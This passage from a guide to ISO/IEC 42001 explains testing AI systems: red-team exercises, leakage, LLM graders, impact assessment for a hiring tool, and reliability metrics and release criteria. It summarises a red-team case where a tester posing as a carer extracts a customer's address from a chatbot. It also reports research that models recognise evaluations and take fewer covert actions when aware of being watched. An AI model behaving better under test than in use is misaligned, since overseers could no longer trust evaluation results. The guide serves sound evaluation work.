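The same method can detect some kinds of bias. The energy supplier could change only the customer's name in a question about tariffs and check that the advice stays the same.

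### Red-team exercises

A benchmark usually represents ordinary use, while in a red-team exercise people deliberately look for failures, as an attacker or a determined customer might. The scope of Part 7 includes identifying risks and forms of attack, planning and carrying out the exercise, and reporting the findings. ISO/IEC intends it to apply to all types of AI system.

The energy supplier has a written requirement that its chatbot never reveal another customer's account details. To test this, the supplier sets up fake accounts to avoid putting real data at risk. It gives five testers two days and agrees with them on what they may try. One tester poses as a customer's carer, and the chatbot reveals the customer's address. The testers record the conversation and the system version, the developers fix the fault, and the testers then try variations on the same approach.

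One successful attack disproves "never". But if all five testers had failed, the supplier would know only that they did not find a way in during those two days. More skilled testers might have succeeded. The number of successful attacks is also a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will see a failure, because the testers were looking for one.

### Test data for the intended use

Representative test data are only an optional measure in B.6.2.4, but the guidance on operation and monitoring in B.6.2.6 is stronger. It recommends that methods of assessing performance reflect the conditions of operation and use as closely as possible.

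The mix of cases in the test data can greatly change how well a system appears to perform. Suppose the X-ray company tests its software on images of 100 fractured wrists and 100 healthy ones. The software flags 90 of the fractured wrists and 10 of the healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have fractures. At the same rates, the software flags 45 of the fractures and 95 of the 950 healthy wrists, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct. A radiologist who expected 90% of alarms to be correct would soon stop trusting the software.

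The source of the images matters too. If most of the fractures in the training data came from one hospital's emergency department, the model may have learned to recognise that department's scanner. Test images from the same hospital would not reveal this, but images from a hospital that supplied no training data might.

Representative data can contain too few examples of rare but serious cases. A sample of 1,000 ordinary wrist X-rays might include only two or three with a metal pin. The company could collect an extra 100 images with pins, but it should report the results on them separately, because adding them to the main set would make it less representative.

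Even a well-chosen test set may contain wrong answers. ISO/IEC defines "ground truth" as the label attached to an item of data and warns that the term does not imply the label is always correct. If radiologists have mislabelled 5% of the images, software that diagnosed every patient correctly would score only 95%.

### Leakage from training data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. The model can then score well by reproducing answers from its training data, so its score overstates how well it will perform on new cases.

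For example, the X-ray company tests its software on 1,000 images of fractures, but 300 of them were also in the training data. The software detects all 300 and 560 (80%) of the 700 new ones. Its score is 86%, just above the company's requirement of 85%. On new patients it would detect only 80% of fractures, which is below the requirement.

The company should divide its data by patient, so that all of one person's images go into the same set. Removing identical files is not enough, because two images of the same wrist taken a week apart are different files that show much the same thing. Developers can also cause leakage by using test scores instead of validation data to choose between versions.

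A company that buys a language model usually cannot inspect the training data, which may include public benchmarks and their answers. An energy supplier, for example, can reduce this risk by writing test questions from this month's customer calls and keeping them off the web. It should also check whether the model provider is allowed to train on the questions it submits. If so, they may be useful only once.

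ISO/IEC describes a compromise for organisations that have too little data for three separate sets. They keep a test set apart and repeatedly redivide the remaining data between training and comparing models.

### Records of testing

An auditor cannot judge a test from its score alone, so the table lists records that a well-run organisation would probably have, each with the supporting wording from the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Apart from clause 9.1, the requirements apply only if the organisation has included the corresponding control.

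| Record | Basis | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the tools used, such as their versions and settings | A.4.4 | shall document tooling; the versions and settings are a sensible choice of detail |
| Information about the data | A.4.3 | shall |
| Where the data came from, when they last changed, how people labelled them, and any known bias | B.4.3 | should |
| How the organisation acquired and selected the data | A.7.3 | shall |
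| Previous uses of the data, which can reveal leakage | B.7.3 | can |
| Requirements for data quality | A.7.4 | shall; the organisation also has to ensure that the data meet them |
| The people who carry out verification, and their competences | A.4.6 | shall |
| Records of verification and validation, as part of the technical documentation | B.6.2.7 | can |
| Results of monitoring and measurement | Clause 9.1 | shall |

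These records should let someone else repeat the test. If the X-ray company's file contains only "detection rate 86%, passed", an auditor cannot tell which version the staff tested or whether the images were new. A better entry would identify the version of the software, the test set and the script, and give the date, the tester's name and a list of the missed fractures. If the file also recorded each data set's previous uses, the auditor could discover that 300 of the test images had been in the training data.

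### Whether the tools need validating

A faulty testing tool can make a bad AI system look good. ISO/IEC 42001 does not expressly require an organisation to validate its testing tools, but two provisions are closely related. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to determine methods of monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation, as applicable, that "ensure valid results". B.6.2.6 recommends ensuring that the means of evaluation, including the choice and management of test data, make the assessment more complete and reliable.

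Published benchmarks can be faulty too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2025) examined ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Its checklist drew on the researchers' own experience, a survey of good practice and problems that others had reported. One benchmark, τ-bench, counted an empty reply as a success on tasks that were meant to be impossible, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on its airline tasks. The researchers found that such faults could overstate or understate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

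Any organisation can copy the do-nothing check. Before relying on its script, the X-ray company can run it on a program that always answers "fracture", one that always answers "no fracture", and ten images whose results staff have worked out by hand. If the script gives the wrong score for any of these, the company has found a fault with little effort.

In practice, the checks on a testing tool can end at a case small enough for a person to work out by hand, which answers the objection that every check would itself need checking. How much checking is worthwhile before that point depends on what the result will be used to decide. A tool that approves releases of medical software deserves more checking than one that ranks drafts of a marketing email.

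### Language models as graders

Organisations increasingly use language models to grade the output of other AI systems, because people cannot read thousands of replies for every new version. The grader is a testing tool, and organisations can validate it by having staff grade a sample of the same replies and comparing the grades.

A single figure for how often a grader agrees with staff can mislead. Suppose staff judge 475 of the chatbot's 500 replies good and 25 bad. A grader that approves everything would agree with staff on 95% of the replies but catch none of the bad ones. The company needs to know both the share of good replies that the grader approves and the share of bad replies that it approves.

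Grading errors also distort comparisons between versions. If a grader approves 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, a chatbot that gives 90% good replies will score 89.5%. A version that gives 70% good replies will score 78.5%, so a 20-point drop in quality shows up as only an 11-point drop in the score.

The company should repeat the check when the supplier updates the grader's model or the chatbot starts to produce different kinds of replies. It should also be careful with a grader built on the same model as the chatbot, since the two may make the same mistakes. If both have learned the same false statement about gas meters, the grader will approve the error every time.

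Good practice for evaluating AI systems is still developing. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an international network of government-backed institutes completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026. Its members were still discussing how to evaluate AI agents.

### Models that can recognise a test

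Validation relies on the assumption that a system behaves in a test much as it will in use. This assumption has become less reliable for advanced language models.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

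There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that the user needs. They found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. A good result in such a test may therefore overstate how well the model will behave after release.

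The problem matters most when a test checks whether a model follows rules that it is able to break, such as keeping customers' details private. It is less serious when a test measures whether a language model can do a task, although a model could in principle hold back. There is little reason to expect the problem in a fracture detector that only classifies images.

An organisation can make its tests more realistic, for instance by using real conversations with the personal details removed. This fits the recommendation in B.6.2.6 to reflect actual use as closely as possible. The organisation can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour after release. If the energy supplier's chatbot never reveals account details in tests but does so in one in a thousand conversations with real customers, the supplier should trust the result from real conversations and find out why the problem didn't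 appear in the tests.

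## Assessing risks to people and society

An organisation can write a test for a harm only after someone has thought of that harm. ISO/IEC 42001 has two processes that help organisations identify harms. In an AI risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), the organisation ranks risks against criteria it has set. In an AI system impact assessment (clause 6.1.4), it works out how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies. Both are compulsory for every certified organisation, whichever Annex A controls it has included.

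### The two assessments

Clause 6.1.1 in the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the organisation to establish and maintain risk criteria, which it uses to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation shall then define a risk assessment process that:

- fits its AI policy and objectives;
- gives consistent, valid and comparable results when staff repeat it;
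- identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives;
- analyses the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, the realistic likelihood "where applicable", and the resulting level of risk;
- compares those levels with the criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Some other standards, particularly those on safety, use the word only for harm. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), warns that this difference often causes confusion.

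The risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, so it can miss harm to people if that harm does not affect the objectives. Suppose a company's only AI objective is to halve the time it takes to hire staff. It could identify every risk to that objective and still overlook the applicants its software wrongly rejects, because rejecting them does not slow down hiring.

The impact assessment must determine the potential consequences for people of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, taking into account the technical and societal context and the applicable jurisdictions. The organisation must document the result.

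The final draft of the companion standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines "foreseeable misuse" as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The term therefore covers much more than sabotage. If the instructions for a ranking tool require recruiters to read every application, a busy recruiter who reads only the first page of results is misusing the tool in this sense.

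techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, from a British trade association, separates the two processes differently: impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts, and risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. This is a helpful first approximation, but it does not quite match ISO/IEC 42001, which defines an impact assessment as a process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts. It also puts the choice of measures in a separate step, risk treatment (clause 6.1.3).

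### From impact assessment to test plan

The organisation is required to consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment (6.1.4), but a plan to evaluate the system for risks to people and societies is only an example in the guidance (B.6.2.4). Under the same guidance, the results of an impact assessment can help the organisation decide how often to evaluate.

A company could therefore record a serious impact, consider it and still not write a test for it. Clause 8.3 makes this harder, because the company must carry out its risk treatment plan and verify that the plan is effective. If the plan includes a measure to stop a ranking tool from favouring younger applicants, the company needs evidence that the measure works, and a test is the obvious source. This duty does not depend on any Annex A control, but clause 8.3 does not require the evidence to exist before release.

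### Controls A.5.2 to A.5.5

Four controls in Annex A cover impact assessment in more detail.

| Control | What an organisation that includes the control shall do | What the guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.2 | Establish a process for assessing consequences for individuals, groups and societies throughout the system's life cycle | When to assess, who does it and how to use the results |
| A.5.3 | Document the results and keep them for a defined period | What to record |
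| A.5.4 | Assess and document potential impacts on individuals or groups | Areas of impact and groups that need specific protection |
| A.5.5 | Assess and document potential impacts on society | Examples of benefits, harms and misuse |

Much of this repeats clause 6.1.4. The main additions are the retention period and the explicit coverage of the whole life cycle.

The organisation's procedures should set out when an assessment is needed (B.5.2). Relevant factors can include how critical the system's purpose is, how complex and automated it is, how sensitive its data are, and whether any of these has changed significantly.

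Dhiman writes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment for systems with high potential impact, but clause 6.1.4 has no such limit. A practical approach, described in the ISO/IEC 42005 draft, is to do a brief assessment first to find out whether the system needs a full one. Half a page might be enough for a tool that sorts photographs of office furniture. An organisation that reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems should document what it means by that term.

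The procedures should also state who performs the assessment. Clause 6.1.4 and the A.5 controls do not require assessors to be independent of the team that built the system, so a product team can assess the impact of its own product. But for internal audits, clause 9.2.2 requires the organisation to select auditors in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. The ISO/IEC 42005 draft recommends considering the assessors' experience, role and access to information, and suggests making someone responsible for contact with groups such as legal staff and labour representatives.

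**Areas of impact.** B.5.2 recommends considering whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, universal human rights, or societies. Two further lists give examples:

- For individuals and groups: fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, security and privacy, safety and health, financial consequences, accessibility, and human rights (B.5.4).
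- For societies: the environment, the economy, government, health and safety, and norms and culture (B.5.5).

The organisation should also take into account the specific needs of groups such as children, disabled people, older people and workers.

The suggested contents of the records include intended uses and foreseeable misuse, predictable failures and the measures against them, the demographic groups the system applies to, human oversight, and effects on jobs and skills (B.5.3). They also include positive impacts, which give a manager reading the record something to weigh the harms against.

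### What the two guidance standards add

ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain recommendations, so a certification body has no requirements to audit against. An organisation cannot be certified to either, but it can use both to prepare for certification to ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, may give a different impression because it repeatedly uses "must" for things the standard only recommends.

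ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is the more useful of the two for someone who has to write an impact assessment. It covers the process from scope to approval and review, and what to document about the system, its data, its setting and the people it affects. According to CMS, the assessment should evaluate how large and how likely each impact is. The annexes contain an example template and a classification of harms and benefits.

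The standard also covers thresholds for "sensitive" uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on people, and "restricted" uses, which laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies constrain. An organisation can decide that a sensitive use needs approval from someone more senior, and it is better to decide this in advance than after a team has spent a year building the system.

ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk management as a whole. It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and adds advice on AI. Several of its entries read only "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018", so readers need both documents. Its added advice is often practical. It recommends keeping an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI, and suggests comparing the risks of a new AI system with those of the system it replaces. It also warns that staff may lose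 expertise as they come to rely on AI for decisions.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retail chain receives 1,200 applications a month for jobs in its shops. It has trained a model on five years of its managers' decisions, and the model ranks applicants by predicted suitability. Recruiters will shortlist the top 400 and choose whom to interview. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

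The team first lists the people the tool could affect, starting with applicants, including those who are older, disabled or returning to work after a break. The list also includes recruiters, who may lose practice at judging applications. The tool could also affect society, because the chain is the largest employer in several towns and its choices affect who can find work there.

The team then looks for foreseeable failures, including one that concerns career breaks. Staff check 2,000 old applications and find that managers interviewed 30% of applicants without a break but only 15% of those with a break of a year or more, even though the two groups had similar experience. A model trained on these decisions will probably give lower rankings to people with career breaks, many of whom have been ill or have cared for children.

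Foreseeable misuse is also a risk. The instructions describe the ranking as an aid, but recruiters are likely to treat everyone below 400th place as rejected.

The chain rates severity as minor, moderate or serious, and likelihood as unlikely, possible or likely. Under its risk criteria, any serious harm that is possible or likely is unacceptable without treatment. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant does only minor harm to the chain, which has more good applicants than jobs, but it can leave the applicant without a wage for months and with no idea why. Clause 6.1.2 requires the chain to assess consequences for individuals as well as for itself, so the team uses the impact assessment to rate the harm as serious. It rates the harm as likely based on the old interview rates, so the chain must treat the risk.

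The team writes the fairness requirement as "Among qualified applicants, the shortlisting rate for those with a career break must be at least 90% of the rate for those without one." If the requirement said only "The tool must be fair", nobody could tell whether the tool had met it.

To decide who is qualified, two recruiters read 1,200 recent applications with the employment dates hidden and without seeing the tool's ranking. The test does not use the managers' past decisions because they are the suspected source of the problem. The recruiters judge 600 applicants to be qualified, so at least 200 qualified people will miss the shortlist however good the tool is. The test checks whether qualified applicants in the two groups miss out at similar rates.

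| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted by first version | Shortlisted by second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a career break | 400 | 240 (60%) | 216 (54%) |
| With a career break | 200 | 84 (42%) | 106 (53%) |
| Second rate as a share of the first | | 70% | 98% |

The first version fails the test. The developers remove employment dates from the data and retrain the model on applications that recruiters have reassessed. They then repeat the test, because removing the dates might not be enough. Other details, such as the year someone left school and the number of jobs since, can often reveal a break. The second version passes and shortlists 322 qualified applicants in total, only two fewer than the first.

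The remaining risk is misuse of the tool. The second version still leaves 278 qualified people among the 800 applicants it does not shortlist. The chain therefore requires recruiters to read 50 randomly chosen applications from this group each month. On these figures, about 17 of the 50 will be from qualified people, which should remind recruiters that a low rank does not mean an applicant is unsuitable. The tool will log whether recruiters open the applications.

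As the designated manager, the head of recruitment accepts the remaining risk and approves the tool for shop jobs only, because the team did not test it for office jobs or promotions. The record includes a caution that the true figure could be below 90%, because the test included only 200 qualified applicants with career breaks. The next section explains how the size of a test limits what it can establish.

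If the second version had failed too, the chain could have followed B.6.2.4 and reconsidered the tool's intended use, perhaps using it only to sort applicants by the shifts they can work.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The chain chose the 90% figure itself. It could have chosen 65%, and the first version would have passed. Critics can fairly object that the organisation that profits from a system decides how much risk other people should bear.

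Letting each organisation set its own criteria is defensible, since an international standard could hardly set one limit for both job applications and film recommendations. The organisation must also commit in its AI policy to meeting applicable requirements (clause 5.2), so it cannot use its own criteria to excuse breaking discrimination law. Repeated assessments must also give comparable results, so if an organisation lowered its limit from 90% to 65% the week after a failed test, an auditor could ask why.

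These replies only partly answer the objection. An auditor can challenge a limit that moves for no good reason, but has much less basis for challenging one that was lenient from the start. Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to identify interested parties and their relevant requirements, but lets it decide which of those requirements to address. Where the law sets no limit, applicants depend on the chain's judgement.

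### Harm to society

Some harms do not show up in a test of a single system. Suppose 40 large employers buy the same ranking tool, and it undervalues people who trained abroad. Each employer sees a small error, but an applicant who trained abroad is rejected by all 40. No employer could discover this from its own data, and the effect on a town where such people stop applying for jobs is hard to measure.

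ISO/IEC 42001 allows organisations to assess risks to people and society without assigning numbers. Control A.5.5 requires them to assess and document societal impacts, which they can do in words, and clause 6.1.2 requires a likelihood only where applicable. Structured questions can make these assessments more thorough. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents a method for auditing AI projects for sustainability and the public interest, which covers 68 topics and 218 questions in four core interviews. Two interviews are with the project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead, so most of the evidence comes from people who run the project.

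*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and found that risk assessment frameworks tend to have detailed structures but too little guidance on how to carry them out. Organisations may therefore need more help than these documents give them. The finding covers the documents as a group and does not single out ISO/IEC 42005.

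The difficulty grows when the organisation writes its test plan. It can easily turn a shortlisting rate into a pass mark, but not a concern such as "fewer people from this town apply for jobs". That concern can be properly documented in the impact assessment without ever affecting a release decision. The chain could reduce this problem by assigning such concerns to a named manager, who must respond in writing before release, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this.

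### Consultation and disclosure

ISO/IEC 42001 also does not require the chain to consult any applicants. It recommends consulting experts, including researchers, subject matter experts and users (B.5.4), but the users of a ranking tool are the recruiters. B.6.1.3 recommends considering the "engagement of interested parties" during development, but does not specify which parties to engage or how.

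Applicants have no right under the standard to see the result either, because the organisation chooses whom to show it to.

The guidance standards go further on consultation, though they are not binding. ISO/IEC 23894 describes dialogue with diverse internal and external groups as important, and notes that stakeholders can help define fairness criteria and recognise bias. According to CMS, a good assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 involves consulting the people a system affects directly and indirectly, including vulnerable groups.

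There are good reasons not to publish the full assessment, which might reveal security weaknesses or show applicants which phrases raise their score. But the chain could publish a summary of what the tool does, which groups the chain tested for, and how someone can ask a person to review a result.

Control A.8.3 provides some protection by requiring organisations that include it to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. This helps only people who know they have something to report, and a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked them.

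Consultation would probably also improve the assessment. The chain's team found the problem with career breaks because someone thought to check old interview rates. Ten conversations with people who had returned to work might have revealed it sooner, along with problems the team never considered. Methods for assessing the impact of AI have not made such consultation easy. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a study of how people judge whether uses of AI are acceptable, observes that earlier work mainly supported AI experts and gave less attention to lay people.

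### How organisations carry out impact assessments

The closest evidence on practice comes from privacy, where impact assessments have a longer history. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. The participants included lawyers, consultants and data protection officers, and 19 came from European countries. The researchers analysed about 27 hours of recordings for recurring themes.

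One study found that organisations rarely followed established methods closely and often used their own ad hoc processes. Assessments seldom considered trade-offs between protection goals. Participants also thought that organisations neglected the interests of data subjects, the people whose data an organisation processes.

The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and referrals, so the sample may not represent the profession. Interviews can reveal problems but not how common they are. The study also covers data protection impact assessments, which differ from the assessments in ISO/IEC 42001. Even so, its findings are discouraging for the standard. EU law requires data protection impact assessments for high-risk processing, and if organisations improvise those, they may well improvise under a voluntary standard too. A certified organisation does at least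 have an outside auditor who can ask to see the results.

Participants saw potential in a single, broader assessment, and discussed building the EU's new fundamental rights impact assessment on top of the existing one for data protection. They also worried about "assessment fatigue". ISO/IEC 42001 allows organizations to combine assessments, but B.5.2 recommends checking whether an existing one, for example on privacy, covers AI well enough. The retail chain's privacy assessment might thoroughly cover who can read applications and when staff delete them, but not how the tool ranks them.

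## Reliability targets and release criteria

A reliability target is a limit on how often an AI system may fail under specified conditions. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the target to the organisation, although a law or a contract may set one. Release criteria are the requirements a system must meet before the organisation releases or deploys it, and they usually include reliability targets.

Suppose a company develops software for emergency control rooms. The software listens to calls and alerts the call handler when a caller seems to be describing a stroke. If it misses a stroke, the patient may get treatment too late. If it raises a false alarm, it may take an ambulance away from someone else. (The example and all its figures are hypothetical.)

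### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 defines none of these words, but its companion standards cover all of them.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 deals with classifiers, which are systems that sort items into classes such as "stroke" and "not stroke". India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), defines accuracy as the number of correctly classified samples divided by the total number of classified samples. If the software is right about 970 of 1,000 calls, its accuracy is 97%.

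CEN's *Software engineering*, the draft second edition of the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its correctness "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so in practice an organisation has to name the conditions that matter. A robust system can still perform badly. For example, software that detects 60% of strokes in both quiet and noisy calls is robust, but it misses too many strokes for a control room to accept.

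ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft on statistical methods, separates robustness inside the intended domain of use from robustness outside it. For example, the domain of a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany includes difficulties such as a cheap microphone or background conversation, but not Austrian German. Results from testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers can be used to warn users what to expect, but the testing does not make it suitable for those speakers.

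Reliability is the broadest of the three ideas. A reliable system consistently does what it should over time. The CEN draft lists its five parts as faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. For example, stroke software that is 99% accurate is still unreliable if it crashes every Saturday night.

The draft puts correctness under a separate heading, functional suitability, but the guidance in B.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 includes acceptable error rates among "reliability and safety requirements". An organisation that writes "the system must be reliable" should explain whether it means few wrong answers, few crashes or both.

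### Error rates and conditions of use

B.6.2.4 in the Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests including acceptable error rates in the evaluation criteria but gives no figures. For systems in operation, B.6.2.6 recommends considering acceptable values based on, for example, experts' advice and how interested parties expect the system to compare with existing practice without AI. The stroke company can do the same before release. Call handlers who ask a standard list of questions miss 10% of strokes, and the doctors the company consults want the software to be clearly better than that. The company decides that the software may miss at most 2% of strokes.

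The guidance also suggests setting an acceptable range for each operational factor, or condition of use. For the stroke software, the most important factor is background noise. The company measures how much louder the caller's voice is than the background, and sets the range at 10 decibels or more. Its target is now to miss no more than 2% of strokes in calls within that range. Without the range, the company and its customers could disagree about whether a miss in a call from a nightclub counts.

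Some uses need stricter values than others. If the company sells the same speech technology to clinics for booking appointments, an error usually means the patient has to call again. The company could accept a 5% error rate and a noisier line for bookings, and keep the lower rate and the narrower range for emergencies.

The most delicate suggestion in B.6.2.4 is that some factors can excuse a missed target, such as poor image resolution or background noise in speech recognition. Suppose the company tests its software on 400 stroke calls and it misses 14 of the strokes (3.5%). The noise was outside the range in 100 of the calls, and the software missed 11 strokes in those. It missed three in the other 300 calls (1%).

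The 1% figure is fair if the company chose the 10-decibel limit before the test. If the developers chose it afterwards, they could have picked whichever limit removed the most misses. Either way, the limit leaves a quarter of these patients outside the target, so the company should report that share next to the 1%.

B.6.2.4 also recommends documenting how the organisation will deal with poor performance caused by such factors. The company could program the software to display "too noisy to assess", so the handler knows to go through the standard questions. ISO/IEC's guidance on evaluating AI quality, *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2024), recommends this kind of backup for outputs that are too uncertain to use, such as a queue for people to handle or a simpler statistical model.

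### What the companion standards contribute

Several of the optional companion standards help with setting and testing targets.

**ISO/IEC 25059** lists quality characteristics that an organisation can use to check its requirements for gaps. The stroke company might notice that it has a target for misses but none for recoverability, such as how soon the software must work again after a crash. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2022), a draft of the first edition, notes that machine learning is expected to have a certain error rate and that improving one characteristic can worsen another. For example, a filter that removes traffic noise may make the software more robust but delay its alerts.

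**ISO/IEC TS 4213** defines measures of a classifier's performance and sets conditions for fair comparisons. Anyone who makes performance claims must account for the test data, including the number of samples and their distribution. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that will replace it, also covers regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendations.

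**The ISO/IEC 24029 series** covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview of methods, and a note in B.6.2.4 refers readers to it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) covers formal methods. According to Part 2, statistics can demonstrate robustness, but proving it takes formal analysis. Part 2 also defines stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity, the extent to which it varies. The two can conflict, since software that never raised an alert would be perfectly stable but not sensitive. The stroke software should be stable when a dog barks and sensitive when "his face looks normal" becomes "his face is drooping".

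The draft of Part 3 is stricter about targets than ISO/IEC 42001. Its current wording requires developers to define robustness thresholds and justify them in the documentation. They must then test each part of the domain against its own threshold, and test meaningful combinations of difficulties as well as single ones. If many of a company's calls combine noise with an unfamiliar accent, for example, the company would have to test the two together as well as separately.

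These documents help an organisation choose what to measure and how, but not what result to accept. The 2024 guidance from ISO/IEC gives no exact thresholds because, according to its introduction, they vary with the nature of each system. An organisation can follow the references from ISO/IEC 42001 through several other standards and still have to choose a threshold such as 2% itself.

### Why the choice of metric matters

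A metric turns test results into a number, and a poor choice can hide the errors that matter most. As an example of a suitable metric, B.6.2.6 mentions the F1 score, which an organisation can choose after assessing the impact of false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (misses). The formula, which the guidance takes from ISO/IEC TS 4213, is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of strokes the software detects, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of strokes it misses. A perfect system scores 1.

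Suppose the company has two candidate systems and tests both on the same 10,000 calls, of which 100 are about strokes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes detected (TP) | 90 | 72 |
| Strokes missed (FN) | 10 | 28 |
| False alarms (FP) | 30 | 4 |
| Recall: share of strokes detected | 90% | 72% |
| Precision: share of alerts that are correct | 75% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Accuracy | 99.60% | 99.68% |

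For System A, F1 is 180 / (180 + 30 + 10), or 0.818. For System B, it is 144 / (144 + 4 + 28), which is also 0.818. If the company required an F1 score of at least 0.8, both systems would pass, although System B misses 28 patients and System A misses 10.

The scores match because F1 depends only on the ratio of errors to detected strokes, with misses and false alarms each counting as one error. System A makes 40 errors for 90 detected strokes and System B makes 32 for 72, which is the same ratio.

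Accuracy is even less helpful, because it ranks System B higher. Strokes are so rare in these calls that a program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TS 4213 advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are known to be reasonably balanced.

TS 4213 offers a variant for errors of unequal cost:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

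Values of β above 1 give more weight to recall. With β = 2, System A scores 0.87 and System B 0.76, which is closer to how a doctor would rank them. But the company still has to choose β, and few hospital managers would know what a score of 0.87 means for patients.

The choice is easier to discuss if we compare the errors directly. System A misses 18 fewer strokes than System B but raises 26 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed stroke does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm (26 divided by 18). A missed stroke surely does far more harm than that.

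The two systems could be the same software with different settings. A classifier usually calculates a score for each call and raises an alert when the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more strokes but causes more false alarms. ISO/IEC recommends that developers set the cut-off with the business users, who know the consequences of each type of error.

The company therefore sets one limit for misses and another for false alarms, since software that flagged every call would never miss a stroke. It allows the software to flag at most 5% of the calls that are not about strokes. That is still a heavy burden, because if one call in 100 is about a stroke, the limit allows about five false alarms for each real case.

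### Control A.6.2.5 and release criteria

Control A.6.2.5 contains two requirements, and the more detailed material on release is guidance. (ISO 9001 and ISO 13485 have release rules of their own, which the comparison with older quality standards covers.)

| Provision | Wording | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.5 | shall | Documents a deployment plan |
| A.6.2.5 | shall | Ensures that the system meets appropriate requirements before deployment |
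| B.6.1.3 | should | Considers release criteria, and who must sign off at each stage, when it defines its development process |
| B.6.2.5 | should | Has a set of requirements for the system to meet before release and deployment |
| B.6.2.5 | can | Includes tests to pass, metrics to meet, user testing to complete and management approvals to obtain |
| B.6.2.5 | should | Takes account of differences between the places where it develops and deploys the system, and of the effects on interested parties |

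The term "release criteria" does not appear in any Annex A control. Control A.6.2.5 covers only deployment, while the guidance also covers release. For a company that sells software, these can be different events. The stroke company releases its software when it ships it to a control room, which may deploy it weeks later. On a narrow reading of A.6.2.5, the company could ship the software first and finish testing while the customer installs it. If it followed the guidance, it would finish testing before shipping.

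Differences between development and deployment can invalidate a test. The company may have tested its model on a powerful server, while the control room runs a compressed version that stores numbers less precisely. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 recommends statistical methods to check that such a change does not push the system past its thresholds. The simplest precaution is to run the release test on the version that customers will use.

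Under the suggestions in B.6.2.5, the system has to pass its tests and meet its metrics, but user testing only has to be "completed". If 20 call handlers tried the software and all of them found the alerts confusing, the company would still have completed its user testing. It can avoid this by specifying a result that the testing must achieve.

The company writes these release criteria:

- **Tests.** The software passes all its functional tests, including one that checks whether the list of standard questions appears when the software fails.
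- **Metrics.** The software misses no more than 2% of strokes, with 95% confidence, in each of four groups of callers and within the noise range. It flags no more than 5% of other calls.
- **User testing.** Twenty call handlers each work through 30 simulated calls, and at least 19 of them respond correctly to every alert.
- **Sign-offs.** The medical director and the head of operations approve the release in writing.

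### How many cases a 2% target needs

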